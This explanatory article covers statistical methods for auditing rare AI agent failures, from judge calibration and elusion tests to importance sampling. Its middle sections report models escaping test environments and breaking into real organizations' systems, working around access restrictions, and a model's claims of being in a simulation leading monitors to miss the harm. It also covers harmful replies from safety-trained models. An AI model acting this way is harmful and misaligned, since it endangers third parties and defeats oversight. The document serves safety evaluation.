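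| Judge alone | 6.6 | none, since the interval misses the true share |

The intervals that used expert labels contained the true share about as often as they should. The three judge-assisted intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than the interval from expert labels alone, so the same precision would require 30% to 36% less reading. Running the judge on more conversations would not have helped much. Its correlation with the experts was 0.59, so even with unlimited conversations, plain PPI++ could have made 100 expert labels only as precise as about 153 without the judge.

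### The same judge with rarer failures

About half of the R-Judge conversations are unsafe, a far higher rate than one leak in 1,000. The table shows how the value of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity depends on the failure rate, assuming the judge can check unlimited items and the auditor reads a random sample. Each number is how many items the auditor would have to read without a judge to learn as much as from reading one item with it.

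| True failure rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.08 |

When failures are common, this judge can replace 80% of the reading. When only 0.1% of items fail, it replaces about 7%, and only if the auditor uses PPI++. At that rate, the other two methods are far worse than having no judge. To halve the reading, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.93%, so that it raised fewer false alarms than there are true failures.

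The order of the columns agrees with a general result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples and an imperfect judge that does better than guessing, PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen and no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. In each row of the table, the value for PPI++ is the value for Rogan-Gladen plus one, and the formulas imply the same for every judge. The difference arises because Rogan-Gladen uses the random human readings only for information about the judge's errors, while PPI++ also uses them as direct observations of the failure rate.

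A fivefold gain is possible only because this judge is much more accurate than the agent. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. The paper is concerned with the newest models, for which no better judge exists, but the limit also matters for safety audits, because an agent that behaves acceptably 99.9% of the time is more "accurate" than almost any judge.

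### When direct reading is cheaper

If an auditor can afford a fixed number of human readings, they can go into calibrating a judge or into counting failures directly. Lee and colleagues work out when calibration with Rogan-Gladen gives the smaller variance, assuming that the judge can check unlimited items. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity q, the failure rate has to lie within

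1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1 / (4 × (2q − 1)²))

A judge with q = 90% is useful for failure rates between 17% and 83%. With q = 99%, the range starts at 1.04%. A judge with q below 85.4% isn't useful at any failure rate. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and none was good enough. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

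Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes, with about 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. Their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ did clearly better, but the ordinary formula would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide from the human labels alone. The judges were probably too weak to add much. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, and a sum of 1 is no better than guessing.

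Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, include the price of the judge. Let θ be the failure rate, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) and *p* the reported rate. Calibrating a judge is cheaper than reading a simple random sample when

(√A + √(D × judge cost / human cost))² < θ × (1 − θ)

with

A = [θ × √(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ) × √(f(1 − f))]² / (s − f)²

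D = p(1 − p) / (s − f)²

A measures the uncertainty from calibration, and D measures the uncertainty from running the judge on a limited number of items. Suppose the agent grants forbidden refunds in 5% of conversations, and a verdict from the 90%/99% judge costs a hundredth as much as a human reading. The left side is then 0.022 and the right side is 0.048, so the judge cuts the cost by slightly more than half. For leaks at 0.1%, A alone is more than twelve times the right side, so even with a free judge, the audit would need more human readings than it would without one.

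The condition somewhat favors the judge because it assumes that the auditor calibrates on the ideal mix of failures and acceptable items, and it leaves out the work of finding those failures.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in six pairs on MMLU-Pro, which consists of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The best result was for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where one calibration label was worth 1.45 direct ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet a calibration label was worth only 0.25 direct ones. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge can score well by accepting nearly every answer.

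In the six favorable pairs, using the judge saved money when a human label cost more than a threshold of $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. Half an hour of expert reading usually costs more than even the highest threshold. For close reading of transcripts, the main obstacle is therefore the judge's limited ability to tell failures from acceptable items, and cheaper models won't fix that.

An auditor who reads a random sample and uses PPI++ gets both calibration and a direct count from the same readings. The comparison treats the two as alternatives, which makes these results look more discouraging than they are. By the rule that adds one to the Rogan-Gladen value, each label could be worth up to about 1.25 direct labels when Claude Sonnet 5 judges GPT-5.5.

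### When the judge's errors change

Human labels are expensive, but reusing old ones can bias the estimate if the failure rate has changed. Suppose the auditor calibrated the judge last month, when 5% of transcripts were failures and the judge's rate was 5.45%. The average difference, human minus judge, was therefore −0.45 percentage points. This month the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge's rate is 1.09%. PPI with the old labels gives 0.64%, more than six times the true rate. With 5,000 old labels, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.0%, which excludes the true rate. Collecting more labels from last month would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

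Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.1%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both months. Lee and colleagues prefer it to PPI for this reason. In their simulations, it stayed unbiased when the calibration and test data had different shares of correct answers, and PPI did not. This advantage depends on the judge making the same kinds of errors at the same rates. Labeling a new random sample of this month's transcripts avoids the problem for either method.

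Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing a calibration can go badly wrong when the judge's errors depend on which model it is evaluating. Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by J, so a low J magnifies any calibration error.

In one test, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro's biology questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. With one set of calibration labels for both models, Rogan-Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points also excluded the true difference. PPI++ should be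 close to right on average when the labeled questions are chosen at random, so an unlucky split of the questions into calibration and test sets may partly explain the error.

On the math questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models. The shared correction still gave a 9-point gap, with an interval that excluded zero, but the true gap was 0.3 points in the other direction. Comparing J between models can therefore reveal a problem, but it can't show that sharing labels is safe. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, each with an interval.

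An airline that retrains its agent has the same problem. If the new agent explains its privacy checks differently and the judge's specificity drops from 99% to 98.9%, the old calibration will show leaks doubling even though the actual leak rate hasn't changed.

### When the labels contain few failures

PPI++ has to estimate λ from the human labels, and with few labels this can lose more precision than the judge adds. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ is more precise than the human labels alone only if the correlation between human and judge is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. For 50 labels, this threshold is 0.14. They also found that choosing λ and estimating the rate from the same labels biases the estimate and tends to make the interval too narrow. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by choosing λ on one half of the labels and applying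 it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

Cross-fitting does not help when the labels contain no failures. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts will contain no leaks 37% of the time. The human verdicts are then identical, so the estimated covariance and λ are both zero, and PPI++ estimates a leak rate of exactly 0% with an interval of zero width. Its nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true rate at least 37% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound from the same 1,000 transcripts is 0.30%, and it is valid without a judge.

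Having a handful of failures among the labels makes a large difference. In the credit card test by Wu and colleagues, the labels included an average of 5.6 frauds, and PPI's intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, as often as intervals from random sampling without predictions.

Martinon and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per group for the ordinary PPI++ interval. Their own R-Judge test averaged 20 labels per domain and still worked, probably because about half of the conversations were unsafe. At a leak rate of 0.1%, 50 labels would include no leaks 95% of the time. For rare behavior, the number of failures among the labels is a better guide to whether the interval will work than the total number of labels.

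Another approach is to restrict the judge's error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate together, keeping the two error rates within 75% Bayesian ranges calculated from the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when items were also grouped by the judge's confidence, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. But with no failures among the labels, the range for sensitivity would be 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the airline judge's actual 90%. The deliberate bias also makes the method hard to defend when the auditor has to guarantee that a failure rate is below some limit.

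For rare failures, the judge is much more useful for choosing which items to read than for adjusting an estimate from random readings. If the auditor treated the 1,089 transcripts the judge flagged as a high-risk stratum and read 232 of them and 768 of the others, those 1,000 readings would give an estimate about as precise as one from 6,000 random readings. With PPI++, 1,000 random readings are only about as precise as 1,080 without it. As with any stratified sample of rare failures, the auditor should still report an exact bound for the unflagged transcripts.

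## What is known when only flagged items are read?

The airline's judge flagged 90 of the 100 leaks. An auditor who reads only the flagged transcripts learns that there were at least 90 leaks, but not whether there were 100 or 1,000. To find out, the auditor needs to know the sensitivity of the *screen*, the automatic filter that selects items for closer review. Sensitivity is the share of actual leaks that the screen flags, and is called *recall* in document search.

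### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar in its cybersecurity exercises. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organizations before publishing the results, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

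A fourth incident came to light in August. The July scan had used an AI agent to search for transcripts, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organization that was going to investigate the incidents. The missed set included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. The earliest incident known until then was from April.

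Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and subagent logs. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic already knew about all four when it began this search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that finding them took a scan of that size.

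### Where a search loses cases

A search can miss a failure because the transcript is outside the sampling frame or because the screen does not flag it. The January incident was outside the frame, so even a better screen of the 141,006 runs would not have found it, and nothing in those runs showed that other runs were missing.

To find gaps in a frame, the auditor needs a second list made for another purpose. Anthropic happened to get one when it prepared the files for METR. The airline's auditor could use the booking system's log of every change the agent made. A refund in that log with no matching conversation would mean that some conversations are missing from the store.

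Before July, many evaluation transcripts had not been screened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. This may help explain why a January break-in went unnoticed for seven months.

Even when the screen flags an item correctly, the person who reads it can misjudge it. Anthropic's automated monitors also check its training environments. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

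The findings of a search also depend on what counts as a case. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins, so they do not contradict its September statement. But anyone who took that statement to mean that the search found nothing else would have been mistaken. After an initial scan of its evaluations, METR (2026) said that it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, which leaves open what a fuller search might find.

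### What it means to find the same four again

The wide search caught all four known incidents. If these were a random sample of all the incidents in the frame, the search would have a recall of at least 47% at 95% confidence, because 0.47^4 is about 5%. Even at 47% recall, the search would miss five further incidents only about 4% of the time, so finding no new incidents would still be informative.

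But the four incidents are not a random sample, because earlier searches had found them and so they are the kind of incident that searches find. All four happened in exercises built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it set up the wide search. Suppose the frame also contains another kind of incident that the search catches only one time in ten. If there were ten of these, the search would have a 35% chance of missing them all, and nobody could tell from its perfect score on the known four.

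The recall of a two-stage search is the product of the recalls of its stages. If each stage catches 90% of the failures that reach it, the whole search catches 81%. Anthropic's first stage probably missed few break-ins of this type, since an agent can hardly attack a system on the internet without some address appearing in the transcript.

The second stage is harder to trust because the reasoning in a transcript can mislead the model reviewing it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run has finished, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The wide search caught that incident, but it might have missed a less conspicuous one with the same kind of reasoning.

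### The elusion test

To learn what a screen misses, someone has to read items it did not flag. Lawyers have a standard procedure for this, the *elusion test*. Parties to a US lawsuit have to make a reasonable search for relevant documents, often with search terms or a classifier. In the test, a reviewer reads a random sample of the documents that a party does not plan to hand over and counts the relevant ones.

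The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn cooling fan, in which the parties disputed missing emails. An agreed order required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and run an elusion test. The sample came from the "null set", which contained both the documents that matched no search term and those that a reviewer had read and judged irrelevant. The test could therefore reveal relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, as well as those the search terms had missed.

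Suppose the airline has 1 million transcripts. A screen flags 10,000 of them, and close reading shows that 400 of these are failures. The auditor then reads a random 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts and finds no failures. The bound for a clean sample puts the failure rate among unflagged transcripts below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 990 hidden failures. The lowest recall compatible with the sample is

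400 / (400 + 990) = 29%

After reading unflagged transcripts for 1,500 hours and finding no failures, the auditor can conclude only that the screen found between 29% and 100% of all failures. If the sample had contained one failure, it would have represented 330 failures among the unflagged transcripts. The estimated recall would be 55%, with a lower limit of about 20%.

An auditor who wants to show a higher recall needs a much larger clean sample:

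| Recall to show (95% confidence) | Hidden failures allowed | Clean unflagged readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 7,400 | 3,700 |
| 80% | 100 | 28,900 | 14,500 |
| 90% | 44 | 63,800 | 31,900 |

The test is much more powerful when relevant items are common. Suppose the million items were legal documents and the screen had correctly flagged 100,000 relevant ones. If 3,000 of the rest were read and none was relevant, at most about 900 relevant documents would remain unflagged, and recall would be at least 99%. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal documents, notes that elusion tests are popular for collections with few relevant documents, because a random sample of the whole collection would contain too few of them to estimate recall. The test avoids that problem, but for such collections it gives only a weak lower limit on recall.

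The failure rate among unflagged items can also be low when the screen is useless. If 1,000 of the million transcripts are failures and the screen flags 10,000 at random, the failure rate among the unflagged ones is still only about 0.1%. The auditor has to compare the number of failures the screen may have missed with the number found.

In another article, ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers coded as relevant and as irrelevant. The airline's readers dismissed 9,600 flagged transcripts as acceptable. If a second reader checks a random 300 of those and finds three failures, the first readers probably missed about 96, and the screen found a larger share of the failures than the audit as a whole did. Rereading some of the 400 confirmed failures checks for the opposite mistake, where acceptable transcripts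 were counted as failures.

Mixing the flagged and unflagged samples before anyone reads them also helps. A reader who knows that every transcript is from the unflagged pile may stop expecting failures and start to skim after several hundred acceptable ones in a row.

An elusion test is close to useless for incidents as rare as Anthropic's. The first stage of the wide search left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If someone read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, there could still be about 471,000 among the rest. To show with 95% confidence that the unflagged transcripts contained no more than four incidents, someone would have to read about 213 million of them, or 45%.

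### Comparing two screens

A second screen can be used to estimate the total number of failures without anyone reading the unflagged items. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. The earlier estimate of how many failures two readers had both missed also used this method.

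Suppose the first screen finds 60 real failures, the second finds 50, and 30 are the same. The second screen caught 30 of the first one's 60, or half. If it caught half of all failures, then its 50 are half of the total:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two screens together found 80 different failures, so about 20 remain. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the total uncertain, and a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 84 to 115 for that total.

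As with the two readers, the estimated total and its range will be too low if both screens tend to miss the same failures. Suppose there are 200 failures, and each of two screens catches 60% of the 100 obvious ones and 10% of the 100 subtle ones. Each screen finds 70, and on average 37 of these are found by both. The formula gives 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132 failures. Since the screens found 103 between them, the auditor would conclude that they missed about 29, when they actually missed 97.

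If neither screen can detect some type of failure, the formula leaves that type out. Two monitors that both treat a model's reasoning as reliable could miss the same break-ins, and their close agreement would make the search look nearly complete. People can make the same mistake. Anthropic's researchers at first accepted what the models wrote about being in a simulation.

The formula can also overestimate the total. A screen for forbidden refunds and a screen for leaked personal data will have few cases in common because they target different failures. If they found 60 and 50 failures with three in common, the formula would give a total of 1,000.

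Anthropic's two searches found three and four incidents, with three in common, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that the searches missed none. But the January transcript was not in the first search's frame, so that search could not have found it. Anthropic also knew the results of the first search when it designed the second, so the two were not independent.

The estimate is more trustworthy if the two screens rely on different evidence, for example if one uses the agent's reasoning and the other uses only its network traffic. Complaints from outside are another independent source, but they can miss incidents. In July, they would have revealed neither of the two break-ins whose victims Anthropic managed to reach.

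### Planting known failures

The auditor can also measure recall directly by adding known failures, called *seeded positive controls*, to the collection and counting how many the screen flags. Suppose the airline's auditor plants 50 transcripts with forbidden refunds and the screen flags 45. The estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% range of 78% to 97%. If the screen has also found 400 real failures, the total is probably about 444, and the range for recall implies a total between roughly 414 and 512.

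Reading 3,000 transcripts for the elusion test left a possible total of up to 1,390 failures. Planting 50 transcripts gives a much more precise estimate, but only by assuming that the screen catches real failures as often as planted ones. If it caught only 30% of the real ones, about 930 failures would be hidden, and a sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. The clean sample is therefore only moderate evidence against a screen that is three times better at finding planted failures than real ones.

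There are good reasons to expect such a gap. People can plant only the failures they have thought of. A transcript written for an audit tends to contain one clear violation, whereas each run in the Anthropic incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Such a transcript may also lack the kind of self-justification by a model that misled the monitor in the Mythos 5 case. If the auditor instead copies failures from earlier audits, the copies will include only failures that some screen or reader found.

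Recorded incidents are more realistic than invented ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, tests on simulated attacks and audits of current traffic among the ways OpenAI evaluates its internal monitoring. Anthropic checked several of its safeguards against its own incidents. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents, and those that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two. But with only three incidents, even if they were a random sample of all incidents, a perfect score would be compatible with a recall as low as 37%.

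Replaying an incident can produce more test cases. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that resembles the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs. The model wrote these transcripts itself, including the excuses, so they should be harder to spot than handwritten ones. But they are all variations on one incident, so even a hundred of them would provide little evidence of how well a screen catches anything else.

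The planted cases should also go through every step of the audit, because a test of one step doesn't count the failures lost at later steps. A few days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. If the airline's screen flags 90% of the planted refunds and the readers, who don't know which transcripts are planted, dismiss a fifth of those as acceptable, the audit's recall is 72%. The estimated total based on 400 confirmed failures is then about 556, instead of the 444 estimated from the screen's recall alone.

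## How can behavior too rare to sample be measured?

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000, such as an agent granting a forbidden refund, takes about 300,000 replies without a failure, and estimating that rate to within 20% takes about ten million replies. Anyone who can modify the model can use fewer replies by making a less safe variant in which the failure is common. They collect failures from the variant and calculate from these how often the original model would fail. This method is called *importance sampling*, and analysts have long used it for rare events in fields such as finance and manufacturing.

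### How importance sampling works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply x gives p(x), the chance that the model writes exactly that reply. For a given prompt, the failure rate is the total probability of all the replies that are failures:

failure rate = Σ p(x) × h(x)

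where h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let q(x) be the chance that the variant writes the same reply. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure rate = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right side is now an average over replies written by the variant. The auditor can therefore draw k replies from the variant and calculate

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

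The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the reply's *weight*. If the variant is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular failure, that failure counts as one hundredth of a failure. These weights correct for unequal chances of selection, as sampling weights do in a survey.

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent for a refund that the policy forbids, and only three replies are possible:

| Reply | Original model | Variant | Weight |
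|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 99.9% | 54% | 1.85 |
| Grants the refund, citing an invented rule | 0.09% | 45% | 0.002 |
| Grants the refund as a goodwill gesture | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 |

The original model's failure rate is 0.1%. A reply from the variant adds nothing to the sum if it is a refusal, 0.002 if it cites an invented rule, and 0.01 if it is a goodwill gesture. On average it adds

0.54 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001

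which is exactly 0.1%. The estimate is therefore unbiased, although the variant fails 46% of the time.

The variance of the estimate is

variance = [Σ h(x) × p(x)² / q(x) − (failure rate)²] / k

With 100 replies from this variant, the standard error is 0.013 percentage points, about an eighth of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 55,500 replies for the same precision.

The ideal variant would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original, with nine invented rules for every goodwill gesture. Every weight would then be exactly 0.001, and a single reply would give the original's exact failure rate. Nobody can build this variant without already knowing the original's failures, but a good variant approximates it by failing often and in the same ways as the original. A variant that fails more often can give a worse estimate if its failures are of a different kind.

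### Failures that the variant hardly ever writes

Suppose another variant grants goodwill refunds half the time but cites an invented rule in only one reply out of 100,000. The estimate is still right on average, but 99% of samples of 1,000 replies will contain no invented rule. Those samples will typically give an estimated failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. The ordinary 95% range, about 0.0094% to 0.0106%, will look very precise because each sample contains about 500 failures with identical weights. In most of the remaining samples, one invented rule with a weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 9%, 90 times the true rate.

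If the variant never cites an invented rule, the estimate is wrong even on average, and sampling more replies only brings it closer to 0.01%. Importance sampling therefore requires a variant that can produce every failure the original can. A high failure rate in the variant doesn't show that it meets this condition.

The weights vary more for long replies because each weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original gives every token in a 100-token reply 1.1 times the probability that the variant does, the reply's weight is almost 14,000.

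### Harmful replies from safety-trained models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how often rare harmful replies occur. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around safeguards, to five open models trained to refuse such requests. Each model received each request 10,000 times, for a total of almost 16 million replies. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful.

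| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For the single try, the model always chose its most probable next token, and Llama 3.1 8B answered about five requests harmfully. With 10,000 tries per request, it answered about 232 harmfully. The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B did up to about 1,000 tries per request, and to more requests after that.

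Some of these replies may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if the model always refused. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's refusals.

The researchers then tried to get the same rates from far fewer replies. For each model, they used a tenth of the requests to choose the less safe variant whose estimates varied least. To keep the variant close to the original, they could blend the two models' predictions or let the original finish replies that the variant had begun. The estimates generally agreed with the 10,000-reply references while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report estimating rates of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that rate, an auditor who sampled 500 replies from the original model would see no harmful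 reply 95% of the time.

The references limit how much this comparison can prove. If one of the 10,000 sampled replies to a request was harmful, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. For such a request, the reference cannot confirm the estimate to within a factor of five. The comparison also excludes requests with no harmful reply in the reference sample, which is 82% of requests for Olmo. It supports the method where 10,000 direct samples are enough to find a harmful reply, but provides little evidence about rarer failures.

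Importance sampling also worked for ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. In tests of two models with 20 questions per behavior, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer behavior.

### How much the wording matters

Each of these estimates applies to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. It refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. The rewordings were not designed to get around safeguards, but they often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. A sample of 10,000 replies is far too small to check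 the lower figure. The high estimates are more credible because the researchers directly sampled replies to the rewordings with the highest estimates and found harmful ones much sooner.

A precise rate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to what users will encounter. To see whether rates for some queries predict the risk for others, the researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and treated the rest as queries after release. If a share F of the evaluation queries have a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

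1 − F^n

For example, if one evaluation query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will. The predictions closely matched the results on held-out queries at different thresholds.

This test was easier than it sounds because each request had 25 rewordings, and the random split put some rewordings of practically every request in both sets. The result shows that the method can usefully predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can do so for the new requests that new users will also make. Forecasters use extreme value theory to estimate how often queries exceed a rate higher than any in the evaluation set, because the set itself contains no such queries.

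### Where the problem came from

Wu and Hilton (2025) introduced the general problem to language model research as *low probability estimation* in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never find it. In their setup, only the input was random. The model always chose its most probable next token, so a given input either always produced the rare output or never did. Angell and colleagues instead hold the input fixed and let the model's reply vary.

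Wu and Hilton, both at the Alignment Research Center, used three small models with one, two and four layers. They fed them eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They used 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of text to find tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of only 65,536 runs of the model. They compared two families:

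- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target token and weights them by how likely they were to occur.
- *Activation extrapolation* never needs to find such an input. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target.

The best extrapolation method splits the model's activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is reliable only if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both outperformed random sampling.

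Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation. Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no input that causes the failure, which could happen when only a secret key triggers it. Training a model to reduce an importance sampling estimate is also much the same as ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for failures and train the model on them. Extrapolation could be a different way to make failures rarer.

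The comparison made all the methods look somewhat better than they were. Many estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens. An auditor would not have those rates, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They scored the methods with a measure that accepts zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both errors were weighted equally, their own method did better than extrapolation on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, an error a safety auditor might reasonably prefer.

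The Alignment Research Center has since developed estimates that need no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that is more efficient than sampling for wide, simple neural networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so auditors can't yet use the method to learn about a language model's failures.

Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to make their variant, and these can be hard to get when the failure is very rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to measure much rarer replies to a fixed prompt by training the variant with a substitute signal, which indicates progress toward the failure before any failure has occurred. They tested more than 300 events on two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters. For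 the simplest type of event, the appearance of a particular token, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, with the computation for training included.

Such estimates are rough. With 128 replies from the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for these very rare events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show whether a new model version fails half as often as the old one.

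### Splitting

*Splitting* makes failures more common in the sample without changing the model. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, and the researcher copies the partial replies that get through each step to have enough samples for the next. If a failure happens once in a million replies, and a reply has to pass six stages to get there, each with a one in ten chance, a few hundred samples per stage can be enough to estimate all six chances. Multiplying them gives the overall rate.

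Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a version of this idea that chemists and physicists have used since the 1990s, for example to simulate proteins. Suppose the original airline agent starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, the researcher pauses and sorts them into groups:

1. Ninety-eight replies are heading for a refusal and two are leaning toward a refund, so the groups have total weights of 0.98 and 0.02.
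2. The researcher gives each group 50 places and fills them with copies drawn at random from that group, in proportion to weight.
3. Each group's weight is divided equally among its copies. The 50 refusals now weigh 0.0196 each and the 50 potential refunds 0.0004 each.
4. The original model continues all 100 replies, and the process can repeat at later pauses.
5. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished replies that are failures.

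If 5% of the potential refunds end in a forbidden refund and none of the refusals do, the sample contains 2.5 failures on average. Their total weight is 2.5 × 0.0004, or 0.1%. Without copying, 100 replies would contain 0.1 failures on average.

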